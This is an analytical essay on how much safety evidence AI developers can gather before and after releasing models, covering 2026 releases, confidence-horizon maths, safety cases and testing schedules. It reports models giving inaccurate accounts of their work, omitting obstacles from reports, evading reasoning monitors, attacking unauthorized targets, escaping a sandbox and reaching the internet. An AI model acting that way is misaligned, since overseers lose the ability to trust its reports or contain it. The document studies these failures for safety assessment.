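OpenAI's releases in 2026 show that a developer can't assume each new version will be better aligned than the last. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Anyone extrapolating from that result would have expected the next version to be at least as well aligned as Astra.

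GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them.

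Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways. It was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before the work was done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. An agent that has learned not to give up may also be slower to accept that it lacks permission, but OpenAI had not established the cause of the problem when it announced the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate and to use the same base model for later versions, with further training that rewards the right behaviour. The company presumably thinks it can correct the problem without starting again.

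OpenAI noticed this regression because the unwanted behaviour was common enough to appear in its tests. If a failure became a hundred times more common, rising from one in 100 million requests to one in a million, it would probably still not appear in a test of 100,000 requests.

Whether a new version is better can also depend on who measures it. UK AISI gave three OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they attacked software suppliers outside the authorized targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that this happened in 0% of runs for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5 and ran all the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. Even so, GPT-6 Astra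 did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests, although OpenAI had found it better at staying within its authorized scope.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after it had held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety findings were again mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. Results from before that adjustment therefore describe a slightly different system.

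GPT-6 Astra was itself harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one measure of safety got worse in each of these three updates. Three cases are far too few to estimate φ, but they don't support an assessor's claim to be 95% sure that an update is no worse in any respect. An assessor can more easily defend a claim about one named failure, with a test that could detect a change in it. Evidence that a new model resists jailbreaks better should not make anyone more confident that it reports its own actions honestly.

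### Systems that never stop changing

These calculations compare two fixed versions. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers systems that have no fixed versions because they learn while people use them. At present, a developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. A chatbot may look up a user's earlier conversations, but this doesn't change its weights. In continual learning, using the system does change its weights, so people are soon using a different model from the one that was tested.

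The safeguards of such a system can weaken without an attack. The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. When the assistant refuses a request and the user objects, the user often has a legitimate purpose. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant may learn to give way to objections, including those of the few users who intend harm. It may also learn about breaking into computers from security researchers who discuss it for good reasons. In either case, the pre-release test results gradually stop describing the system.

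The subtraction rule shows how quickly confidence can fall. Suppose a system changes once a day and an assessor is 99.9% sure that each change does no harm. The doubts can add up to 36.5% over a year. Without new evidence, an assessor who began the year certain that the system met its safety claim could be only 63.5% sure of it by the end. To keep the added doubt to 5%, the assessor would need to be about 99.986% sure of every change. By the same formula as before, that level of confidence would take a record of about 7,300 harmless changes, or 20 years of daily updates.

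Testing the system continuously would supply new evidence, but a system that also learns from the tests might learn to recognise them and behave well only while being tested. The essay suggests several other responses, none of them fully developed. A regulator could require new tests whenever a model has changed by more than a set amount since the version that testers examined. Developers could keep detailed logs of what the model has learned, or separate the parts that carry out safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Researchers might also learn to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there, which could reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers. Current methods for studying those mechanisms mostly assume that the model doesn't change.

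According to the January 2026 essay, continual learning had not arrived at scale for leading models and was probably still some way off. But a product can change daily without it. The daily retraining in the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues fixes vulnerabilities quickly, but it also leaves each version with at most a day's record before the next change. The developer can count older evidence only by arguing that each night's retraining did no harm.

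## Can a system be released while the evidence is still coming in?

If every version of an AI system needed a long clean record before its release, none could be released, because much of that record can only come from public use. Whether it is reasonable to release a system on partial evidence depends largely on how much damage its first failures would do.

### Learning from use

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden jump. If that were right, developers could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and a careful developer would treat those systems with more caution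 than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it at first held back for fear of malicious use. The company now expects many smaller steps, in which case the developer can learn from each release how people misuse the system, and society has time to adapt before a more powerful one arrives.

The best recent evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Access was limited and monitored. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public code site. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, and OpenAI's existing tests had not covered this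 kind of persistence. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

This is a strong argument for trying a model on a small scale first, but a weaker one for releasing it to the public, since monitored use inside the company was enough to reveal the problem. The failures also came from the model's own behaviour, so they show little about what attackers would do with it. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly but could not fully undo it, because other people in the same coding competition had already used the method in their own entries.

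Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of its approach subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a dispute about the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is before release. A developer who needs proof of danger will then release a model that a developer who needs proof of safety would hold back. OpenAI's document does leave room for waiting, though. It mentions limiting some future models to trusted users or constrained settings, or releasing only tools made with a model and not the model itself.

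*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's position, which accepts much of OpenAI's argument. For most risks, the paper recommends a strategy called "observe and mitigate". The developer releases the system in stages, watches for harm through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and then adds safeguards for the problems that occur. Restrictions that come too early can remove benefits without preventing harm. The paper's example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains and did not make flying more dangerous.

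They make an exception for severe harms, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. Nobody can wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, they had to rule this out by calculation, because a test could have ignited it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this caution. Precautions against a harm that has never happened rest on limited evidence, so they are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. As a compromise, they propose preparing now for risks from capabilities they can already foresee and postponing the rest until there is more evidence. That works only if capabilities don't suddenly advance far beyond what researchers expect, so Google DeepMind relies on gradual progress almost as much as OpenAI does. Shah and colleagues also think progress could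 speed up greatly once AI systems do more of the research, which would leave little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

The two companies therefore disagree mainly about which harms are too serious to learn from as they occur in use. Shah and colleagues count human extinction as severe, but not a fatal crash of a self-driving car, since ordinary cars crash regularly. They say that society should decide about everything in between. At present, though, the developer usually decides, and it loses money by waiting.

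### The confidence horizon

Even when society is willing to risk a harm, the developer must decide how fast to widen access. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much further use a trouble-free record can justify. They call this amount the confidence horizon. If an assessor wants to be 95% sure of no accident, the horizon is the longest period of further use for which the record supports that confidence.

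Let P be the assessor's confidence, before any use, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability q per use. After T clean uses, the chance that the next kT uses will also be clean is

R = (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T)

The assessor has no opinion about q, so the method takes the value that makes R smallest, which is conservative Bayesian inference again. Write x for (1 − q)^T, the chance that a faulty system would have stayed clean so far. The formula becomes

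R = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

T has dropped out, so only the ratio k between future and past use matters. With P at 92% and k at 5, the least favourable x is about 0.69, which describes a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and has an 84% chance of appearing in the next period, which is five times as long. Even then R is about 95%. An assessor who starts out 92% sure that the system is faultless can therefore be about 95% confident that a clean record will continue for a further period five times as long.

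Most of that confidence comes from the 92%. With the flat prior of Littlewood and Strigini, the chance of getting through a further period five times as long as the past record without failure is only one in six. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about very long horizons, where the assessor needs almost as much confidence before any use as they want afterwards.

If use is constant, five times the use takes five times as long. If the number of vehicles or customers is growing, the same amount of use is over sooner. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. Total use then grows with the square of time, because the fleet is larger each month. After a time t, the horizon h in calendar time satisfies

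(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, h is about 1.45t, so a year without an accident justifies about 17 more months of use, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. Software can spread faster than factories can build cars. If its use has been growing exponentially, total use grows at the same rate, and h is log₂(k + 1) times the doubling time. The table assumes one year without an accident and a required confidence of 95%. Its first four columns follow from the results of Bishop and colleagues, and the last applies the same reasoning to a product whose use doubles every 60 days.

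| Confidence beforehand in no faults | Further use justified, as a multiple of past use | Horizon with constant use | Horizon with steady growth | Horizon with use doubling every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 73 days | 35 days | 16 days |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year | 5 months | 60 days |
| 90% | 3 | 3 years | 1 year | 120 days |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years | 17 months | 155 days |
| 93% | 10 | 10 years | 28 months | 208 days |

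In the last column, the horizon would be almost the same after two clean years as after one, because the product's rate of use grows along with its record.

In one of their examples, a company runs five self-driving vehicles on a restricted site for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without an accident. With k = 5, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. When the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, which gives the company more time to decide what to do next.

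A public launch of an AI system can be far more abrupt. If a 60-day preview has one-thousandth of the launch's daily traffic, the same k of 5 justifies 300 days of preview traffic, which the public will use up in about seven hours.

The method also requires confidence that the system is faultless, and Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be seriously confident of that for a complex system based on machine learning. For such systems they suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a self-driving car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90% sure of avoiding an accident during testing. This gives k = 3. One car can drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. At 10,000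 kilometres a month per car, the approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that the company needs new evidence from other sources, such as simulations, to support a lower failure rate.

A single accident removes all the confidence that this method provides. Bishop and colleagues think that is appropriate early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. They also assume that neither the system nor its use changes. For a product with frequent upgrades, the method applies only between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade did no harm.

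### Whether a warning comes first

Releasing in stages does not by itself make the first failure less likely. In the example with 92% confidence, a developer who keeps going until something goes wrong faces up to an 8% chance of an eventual failure, whether the release starts with twenty customers or twenty million. A small stage limits how many more failures happen before the developer reacts. That is very valuable if each failure harms a few people, but it does not help if the first failure is a catastrophe, which supports the exception that Shah and colleagues make.

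Releasing a system in stages can still protect against severe harm if smaller failures usually come first. Suppose that one dangerous lapse in a hundred leads to severe harm, and that the developer notices half of the others and stops the system the first time it notices one. The chance that severe harm comes before any warning is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%. If the developer notices only one in twenty of the others, the chance is about 17%. OpenAI's long-running model fits this pattern, because its escapes from the sandbox did little damage and people noticed them. There is less reason to expect such warnings when an attacker hides failed attempts and needs to succeed only once.

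### A safety case with a deadline

In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to show how a developer could release a model while attackers are still looking for ways to misuse it. They assume that the model could help someone cause great harm without safeguards. The developer has to show that getting this help despite the safeguards takes so much time and effort that most attackers give up.

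Experts first estimate how many novices a year would attempt a particular kind of attack, how long they would persist, and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of work, both without an AI assistant and with one that has no safeguards. The red team supplies the missing number, E(r), which is the time needed to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

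p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after the stated time. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The added risk is this figure for the guarded assistant minus the figure for a world without the assistant. (The printed formula for a world without the assistant uses the success curve of the unguarded one, which must be a slip, since it would make the added risk negative.)

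The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Twenty people a year make an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Assistant whose safeguards take 60 days to evade | 120 | 10% | 0.10 |

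The unguarded assistant adds 0.29 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.09, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the added risk. If evading the safeguards took 240 days, the assistant would save the attacker no time and so add no risk.

Sixty days is a demanding requirement for a safeguard. An expert at UK AISI took about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended system in 2025. A novice who needed twenty times as long would spend 140 hours, or about 18 working days. Account bans would add to that time, but Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this delay separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts can't do much testing. In the main test, the red team keeps its accounts and the developer adds time to a tester's score for every ban that would have happened. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

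The estimate of how long attackers will persist is probably the weakest input, because no experiment can supply it and the result depends on it heavily. If 20% of the attackers in the example would keep going for 120 days, the added risk would be 0.19 successes a year, more than twice as much. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious values. Their model keeps the number of attempts the same every year, even after someone publishes a jailbreak. It seems more likely that an easy method would attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

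Another premise of the safety case, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, has weaker support than it did. One reason given for it in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. By 2026, GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than a fifth of Apollo Research's samples. Suspecting a test is not the same as faking good behaviour, but it makes this reason harder to rely on. A second reason is that a model with hidden aims of its own would be unlikely to have aims that involve helping amateurs cause large-scale harm, and this reason holds up better.

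After release, the red team keeps looking for new attacks. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the agreed threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues say that the length of this grace period is arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to finish what they have started, so a month is short enough in that example.

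The month begins only when the developer learns of the problem. If a universal jailbreak goes unnoticed for 60 days and the repair takes another 30, all three months are used up. With the invented median delay of 60 days from the earlier discussion of misuse reports, this would happen about half the time. The danger is smaller than it sounds because a secret jailbreak helps only the few people who know it. One that spreads widely enough to raise the overall risk will probably also reach a red team that watches the places where people trade jailbreaks.

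The argument has no similar remedy when harm comes quickly. The ShinyHunters intruders took over a company's cloud system in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't react in time to such threats, and they leave them for future work. This is a serious gap for the 2026 releases, which raised concern mostly about cyberattacks.

The developer must also be willing to restrict access. Anthropic showed that this is technically easy when it switched off Fable 5, but it did so on government orders. A company deciding alone would lose revenue by restricting access, and its own staff might argue that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall.

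### Who went first in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

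Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that after about a month the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Repairs were much slower in open-source projects, where Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and that they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

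This head start made a later public release less dangerous, because attackers cannot use the model to exploit flaws that have already been repaired. That benefit does not depend on evidence about safeguards. The programme could provide very little such evidence, because its partners had permission to look for software flaws, which safeguards on a public model are supposed to prevent strangers from doing. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models.

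In June, researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public successor to Mythos Preview. Amazon's cloud business had been one of Mythos Preview's launch partners, but weeks of authorised work with that powerful model had not shown whether Fable 5's filters would withstand attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter first stage, which the company had not planned. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to, and that it did not think this should become the usual procedure because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. OpenAI had rated all three models in the family High, its second-highest risk level, for both cyber and biological or chemical risk, and it planned to continue testing during the preview. The preview lasted only weeks. According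 to Quartz, OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after the government approved it.

The main findings about GPT-5.6's safeguards came from automated attacks, private red teams and UK AISI, none of which needed the 20 partners. The partners' use could show whether the model worked well and whether its filters blocked legitimate requests. Few outsiders could judge even this, since the group was largely undisclosed, as a podcast panel summarised by IBM pointed out. One panellist, Lauren McHugh Olende, said the voluntary period for regulators to review a model before release had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

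The evidence that changed OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra came from evaluations before release. The release began only days after the company settled on the Critical rating, and the first weeks of customer use could have revealed little about misuse because reports arrive slowly. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, never got past internal testing, so testing without customers can still stop a release.

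### Early users who are not attackers

Limiting a preview to trusted partners reduces harm because they are unlikely to misuse the system, but for the same reason the preview reveals little about how well the safeguards stop misuse. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be strong, letting through one serious attack in 10,000, or weak, letting through one in ten. If none of the early users tries to misuse the system, no attack will get through in either case. The developer then has no reason to change its estimate, however long the preview lasts.

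Two failed attacks during the preview would raise the probability that the safeguards are strong to 55%. Reaching 95% would take 28 failed attacks, if the attacks were independent and the developer would have noticed a success. Even a trusted group may include some attackers, since criminals steal customers' keys, but a developer can hardly plan on getting evidence this way.

The most direct remedy is to hire attackers for every stage and give them ordinary accounts. The developer can then require a set number of attack hours before moving to the next stage, for instance 3,000 skilled hours without a universal jailbreak, rather than a number of quiet days. If the monitoring staff don't know about the test, it also measures the share of attacks they detect. Partner security companies with access to the unrestricted model could also spend part of the preview attacking the filters planned for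 the public version.

A developer could also choose early users at random from the public. If 2,800 people would each make one serious attack after a full launch, a random 1% of accounts should include about 28 of them. Attackers could open extra accounts to improve their chances of getting in, which would make the test harder. Random selection gives much better evidence than choosing respected companies, but it also gives real attackers access to the system, so it is suitable only where the developer can tolerate some successful misuse.

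Before releasing a more dangerous model, the developer could first put the new safeguards on a weaker model that anyone can use. People who get past them gain little, and the developer learns how they did it. Anthropic's public demonstration of its filters in 2025 worked in a similar way. The drawback is that a serious criminal who finds a good jailbreak has a strong reason to save it for a more capable model.

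Someone also has to decide when a stage has produced enough evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes that a government body or an accredited third party should check the safety case before approving a system, and that a registry should store each approved version so that overseers can trace later changes. The US government played a similar role when it approved the wider release of GPT-5.6. An outside body would be more useful if the developer had committed in advance to what evidence each stage must produce, because people are tempted to treat a month without incidents as that evidence.

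### Releases that nobody can take back

IBM reports that Chris Hay, an IBM engineer on the same podcast, thought it best to put everything out in public rather than run a small preview, so that everybody discovers the true problems and the developer can then fix them. A public release brings in the attackers that a small preview lacks. But this approach assumes that the harm in the meantime is bearable and that the fix reaches the people who would misuse the system.

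The second assumption fails when a company publishes a model's weights. The company can publish a corrected version, but attackers will keep the copy that suits them and run it without the safeguards. The company also can no longer intervene or see how people use the model.

Every argument for releasing a system on partial evidence relies on being able to stop. OpenAI could pause its long-running model, a car company can take its fleet off the road when the confidence horizon gets too short, and the hypothetical developer in the 2025 safety case can cut off access within a month. That safety case covers only models the developer runs on its own servers. In the invented example, a universal jailbreak that lasted a month would raise the expected number of successes by about 0.017 before the developer closed it. Over three years, including that month, the guarded assistant would add about 0.29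 expected successes. If the developer had published the weights, attackers would have had the unguarded assistant from the first day, and the figure would be 0.87.

A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to show that the model would be acceptably safe with no safeguards. OpenAI accepts part of this when it says that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious party could modify them, for example by further training. Besides testing the product as customers see it, the red team has to remove the safeguards, train the model for the harmful task and measure how much the model helps with that task.

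Staged release is still possible, but the stages have to come before the developer publishes the weights. The developer can offer the model on its own servers for several months, watch what people try to do with it, and then publish the weights. Its findings about the model's abilities will still apply after publication, but its findings about the filters won't, because the filters do not come with the weights.

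One argument for publishing even a model that adds some risk is that open models might make society more resilient and so offset the danger. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it outside their safety case. Defenders could use open models to find and repair software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. In the formula, such repairs lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does if it succeeds. But Anthropic's figures from May show how far repairs can lag behind discovery, and an attacker with the same weights needs only one unrepaired flaw.

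The developer also has to allow for attackers' future tools, including better ways to train a published model further and combine it with other software. If the model is still on the developer's own servers, they can respond to new results by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. After publication, the developer can only use new results to warn other people what to defend against.

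## How much evidence fits into a short development schedule?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can continue gathering evidence after release, but usually only for a few weeks or months before a new version takes over most of the traffic. Testing time before release is also short, because each week of testing delays sales.

### From six months to seven weeks

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to test OpenAI's o3 model, whereas the earlier GPT-4 was tested for six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the testing found it less thorough and short of resources. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models on dangerous material to see how much help they could give after that.

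OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is convincing for question-and-answer tests, because a program can send a model 100,000 questions in an afternoon. It is less convincing for tests that involve further training a model on dangerous material, which need custom data and outside experts. Automation also doesn't replace the time people need to get to know a system. A tester who works 40 hours a week can spend about 1,040 hours on a model in six months, but only 40 in a week. Hiring 26 times as many testers for that week would match the total hours, but none of them would know the model as well.

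A developer can also start early by testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company's response implies that the remaining training did no harm, which needs its own evidence, just as it would for an update.

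A week of testing may be enough to find out whether a model can do something, but it is not enough to find out how often strangers will get round the model's safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release for tests even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing a large funding round. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and the company released it.

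By 2026, leading developers were releasing new models every couple of months. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of the year, down from about 170 days in 2023. Later gaps have been similar. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers 56 days after the public release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in the five months to 9 November, about once every 11 weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. Older versions often stay on sale for a while, but evidence about their safety builds up more slowly once most customers have moved on.

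The US government's review is shorter than the median gap. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. R&D World describes this as "down from 90" without saying which rule or draft contained the 90 days, so the phrase is not evidence that a 90-day review ever took place. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar voluntary review of up to 30 days and suggested that it could later become mandatory. According to Business Standard, its tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by agents to bypass their safeguards, and would be updated every quarter. A developer that releases a model every 49 days would sometimes face the same tests twice in a row, which would make them easier to prepare for.

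### What 14, 30, 49 and 90 days can yield

The table assumes a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day, staff who properly check 10,000 of its answers a day, and ten testers who each attack it for 40 hours a week. It also assumes that nobody finds a failure. The bounds come from the rule of three, and the last column uses the reporting-delay formula with its invented median of 60 days.

| Length of time | Requests answered | Upper bound on the failure rate, from checked answers | Hours of attack | Upper bound on universal jailbreaks | Share of eventually noticed misuse already known |
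|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 billion | 1 in 47,000 | 800 | 1 per 270 hours | 8% |
| 30 days | 30 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1,700 | 1 per 570 hours | 15% |
| 49 days | 49 billion | 1 in 160,000 | 2,800 | 1 per 930 hours | 24% |
| 90 days | 90 billion | 1 in 300,000 | 5,100 | 1 per 1,700 hours | 38% |

Not every period can supply every kind of evidence. A government review before release can produce attack hours and test results, but no reports of misuse by strangers, because there is no public traffic to observe.

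Short tests are good at exposing weak safeguards. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find, as in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test, ten testers will probably find it on the first day. If it takes 1,000 hours on average, they have a 55% chance of finding it within 14 days, 82% within 30, 94% within 49 and over 99% within 90. Longer tests matter most to a developer that believes its safeguards are strong and wants to show it.

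The ten testers can divide their work, but some attacks depend on one person's growing knowledge of the system. One tester can put in 80 hours in 14 days, about 170 in 30 days and 280 in 49. If an attack takes a single skilled person 200 hours to work out, no number of testers on that schedule will find it within 30 days.

More testers also can't shorten the time that real attackers need to prepare. In the earlier invented example, an attacker needed 60 days of work with an unguarded assistant and 120 days with a guarded one. Neither would have finished within 49 days, so a lack of successful attacks in that time would be just as likely without safeguards. Even after 90 days, only attackers who began in the first month with the unguarded assistant could have finished. The expected number of successes would be about 0.025, so there would still be no successful attacks about 97 times in 100.

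Reports keep arriving after a new version has replaced the old one. With the same invented delay and steady use, the developer knows of 24% of a version's noticeable misuse when it replaces that version after 49 days. It knows of 57% after another 49 days, when it is due to replace the successor too. When deciding about its third version, the developer therefore knows much less about how people misused the second than about how they misused the first. With 170 days between versions, as in 2023, it would have known of 56% by the time it replaced each version.

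### More users and more testers

Exposure is the easiest of the three to speed up. If a product has three and a half times as much daily traffic as it had in 2023, a new version gets as many requests in 49 days as a version then got in 170. For accidental failures, this is a good reply to complaints about short schedules, provided that someone can reliably check enough of the product's answers.

More users probably also means more attackers, but having many attackers at once doesn't give anyone more time to learn. If the first report of a flaw took 110 days, the median for conventional software, most versions on a seven-week schedule would be out of date before it arrived. Attackers on AI systems may well be faster, since anyone can start attacking a chatbot by typing to it.

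AI testers can do much more in a fixed time than people can. About 2,100 GPUs could complete the 700,000 GPU hours of OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 in 14 days. AI testers also work at night and can pass on everything they have learned to the next copy. The UK AI Security Institute still broke that model's safeguards, so machine hours are not equivalent to the same number of expert hours.

A developer that reports only machine time should also report how to convert it to expert time, which it could measure on an old version that experts have already broken. Suppose the experts took an average of seven hours to find a jailbreak, and the AI testers take 10,000 GPU hours to find a comparable one. A search of 700,000 GPU hours would then equal about 490 expert hours, and finding nothing would support a bound of at most one jailbreak per 160 expert hours. The conversion would hold only for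 the kinds of attack that the AI testers can find.

AI can speed up the search for attacks and the grading of answers, and it might help investigators connect incidents. But it can't help a victim who doesn't use it notice a theft sooner, and it can't make criminals attack earlier than they planned.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic made more time for safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, attributes the company's first slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results) on models it meant to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company used the time to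 strengthen the security of its research environments, run extra red-team exercises and extend its monitoring.

Two weeks is enough to do that kind of work and run a first test of it, but not to gather much evidence about misuse. OpenAI's other step was more open-ended. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and collect more evidence of alignment. The hold depended on what OpenAI found, but a small run can reveal only problems that occur on a small scale, so OpenAI would still have to argue that the large run would not create new ones.

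Outsiders could not easily tell how much evidence would be enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as wanting "the time necessary to meet those standards". The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when its normal pace would return.

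A second pause followed in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises how OpenAI described it in an 18 November account of its risk management. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a "control room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

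Staff can easily gather evidence for a control of this kind in 11 days. They can give the order 300 times in realistic conditions, and if it works every time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. The 300 trials take about three hours at 35 seconds each. They test whether the switch works once somebody decides to use it, but not how soon anyone will notice that a model is misbehaving. Checking the network isolation is harder. Engineers can confirm in minutes that the route the model used is closed, but they have no list of the other routes a more capable model might find.

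Eight days after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Continuing a run would then depend on a finding about its safety. The November account acknowledges that the company's safety cases slow its releases, and presents the delay as a trade-off for greater confidence.

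### Anthropic's delays

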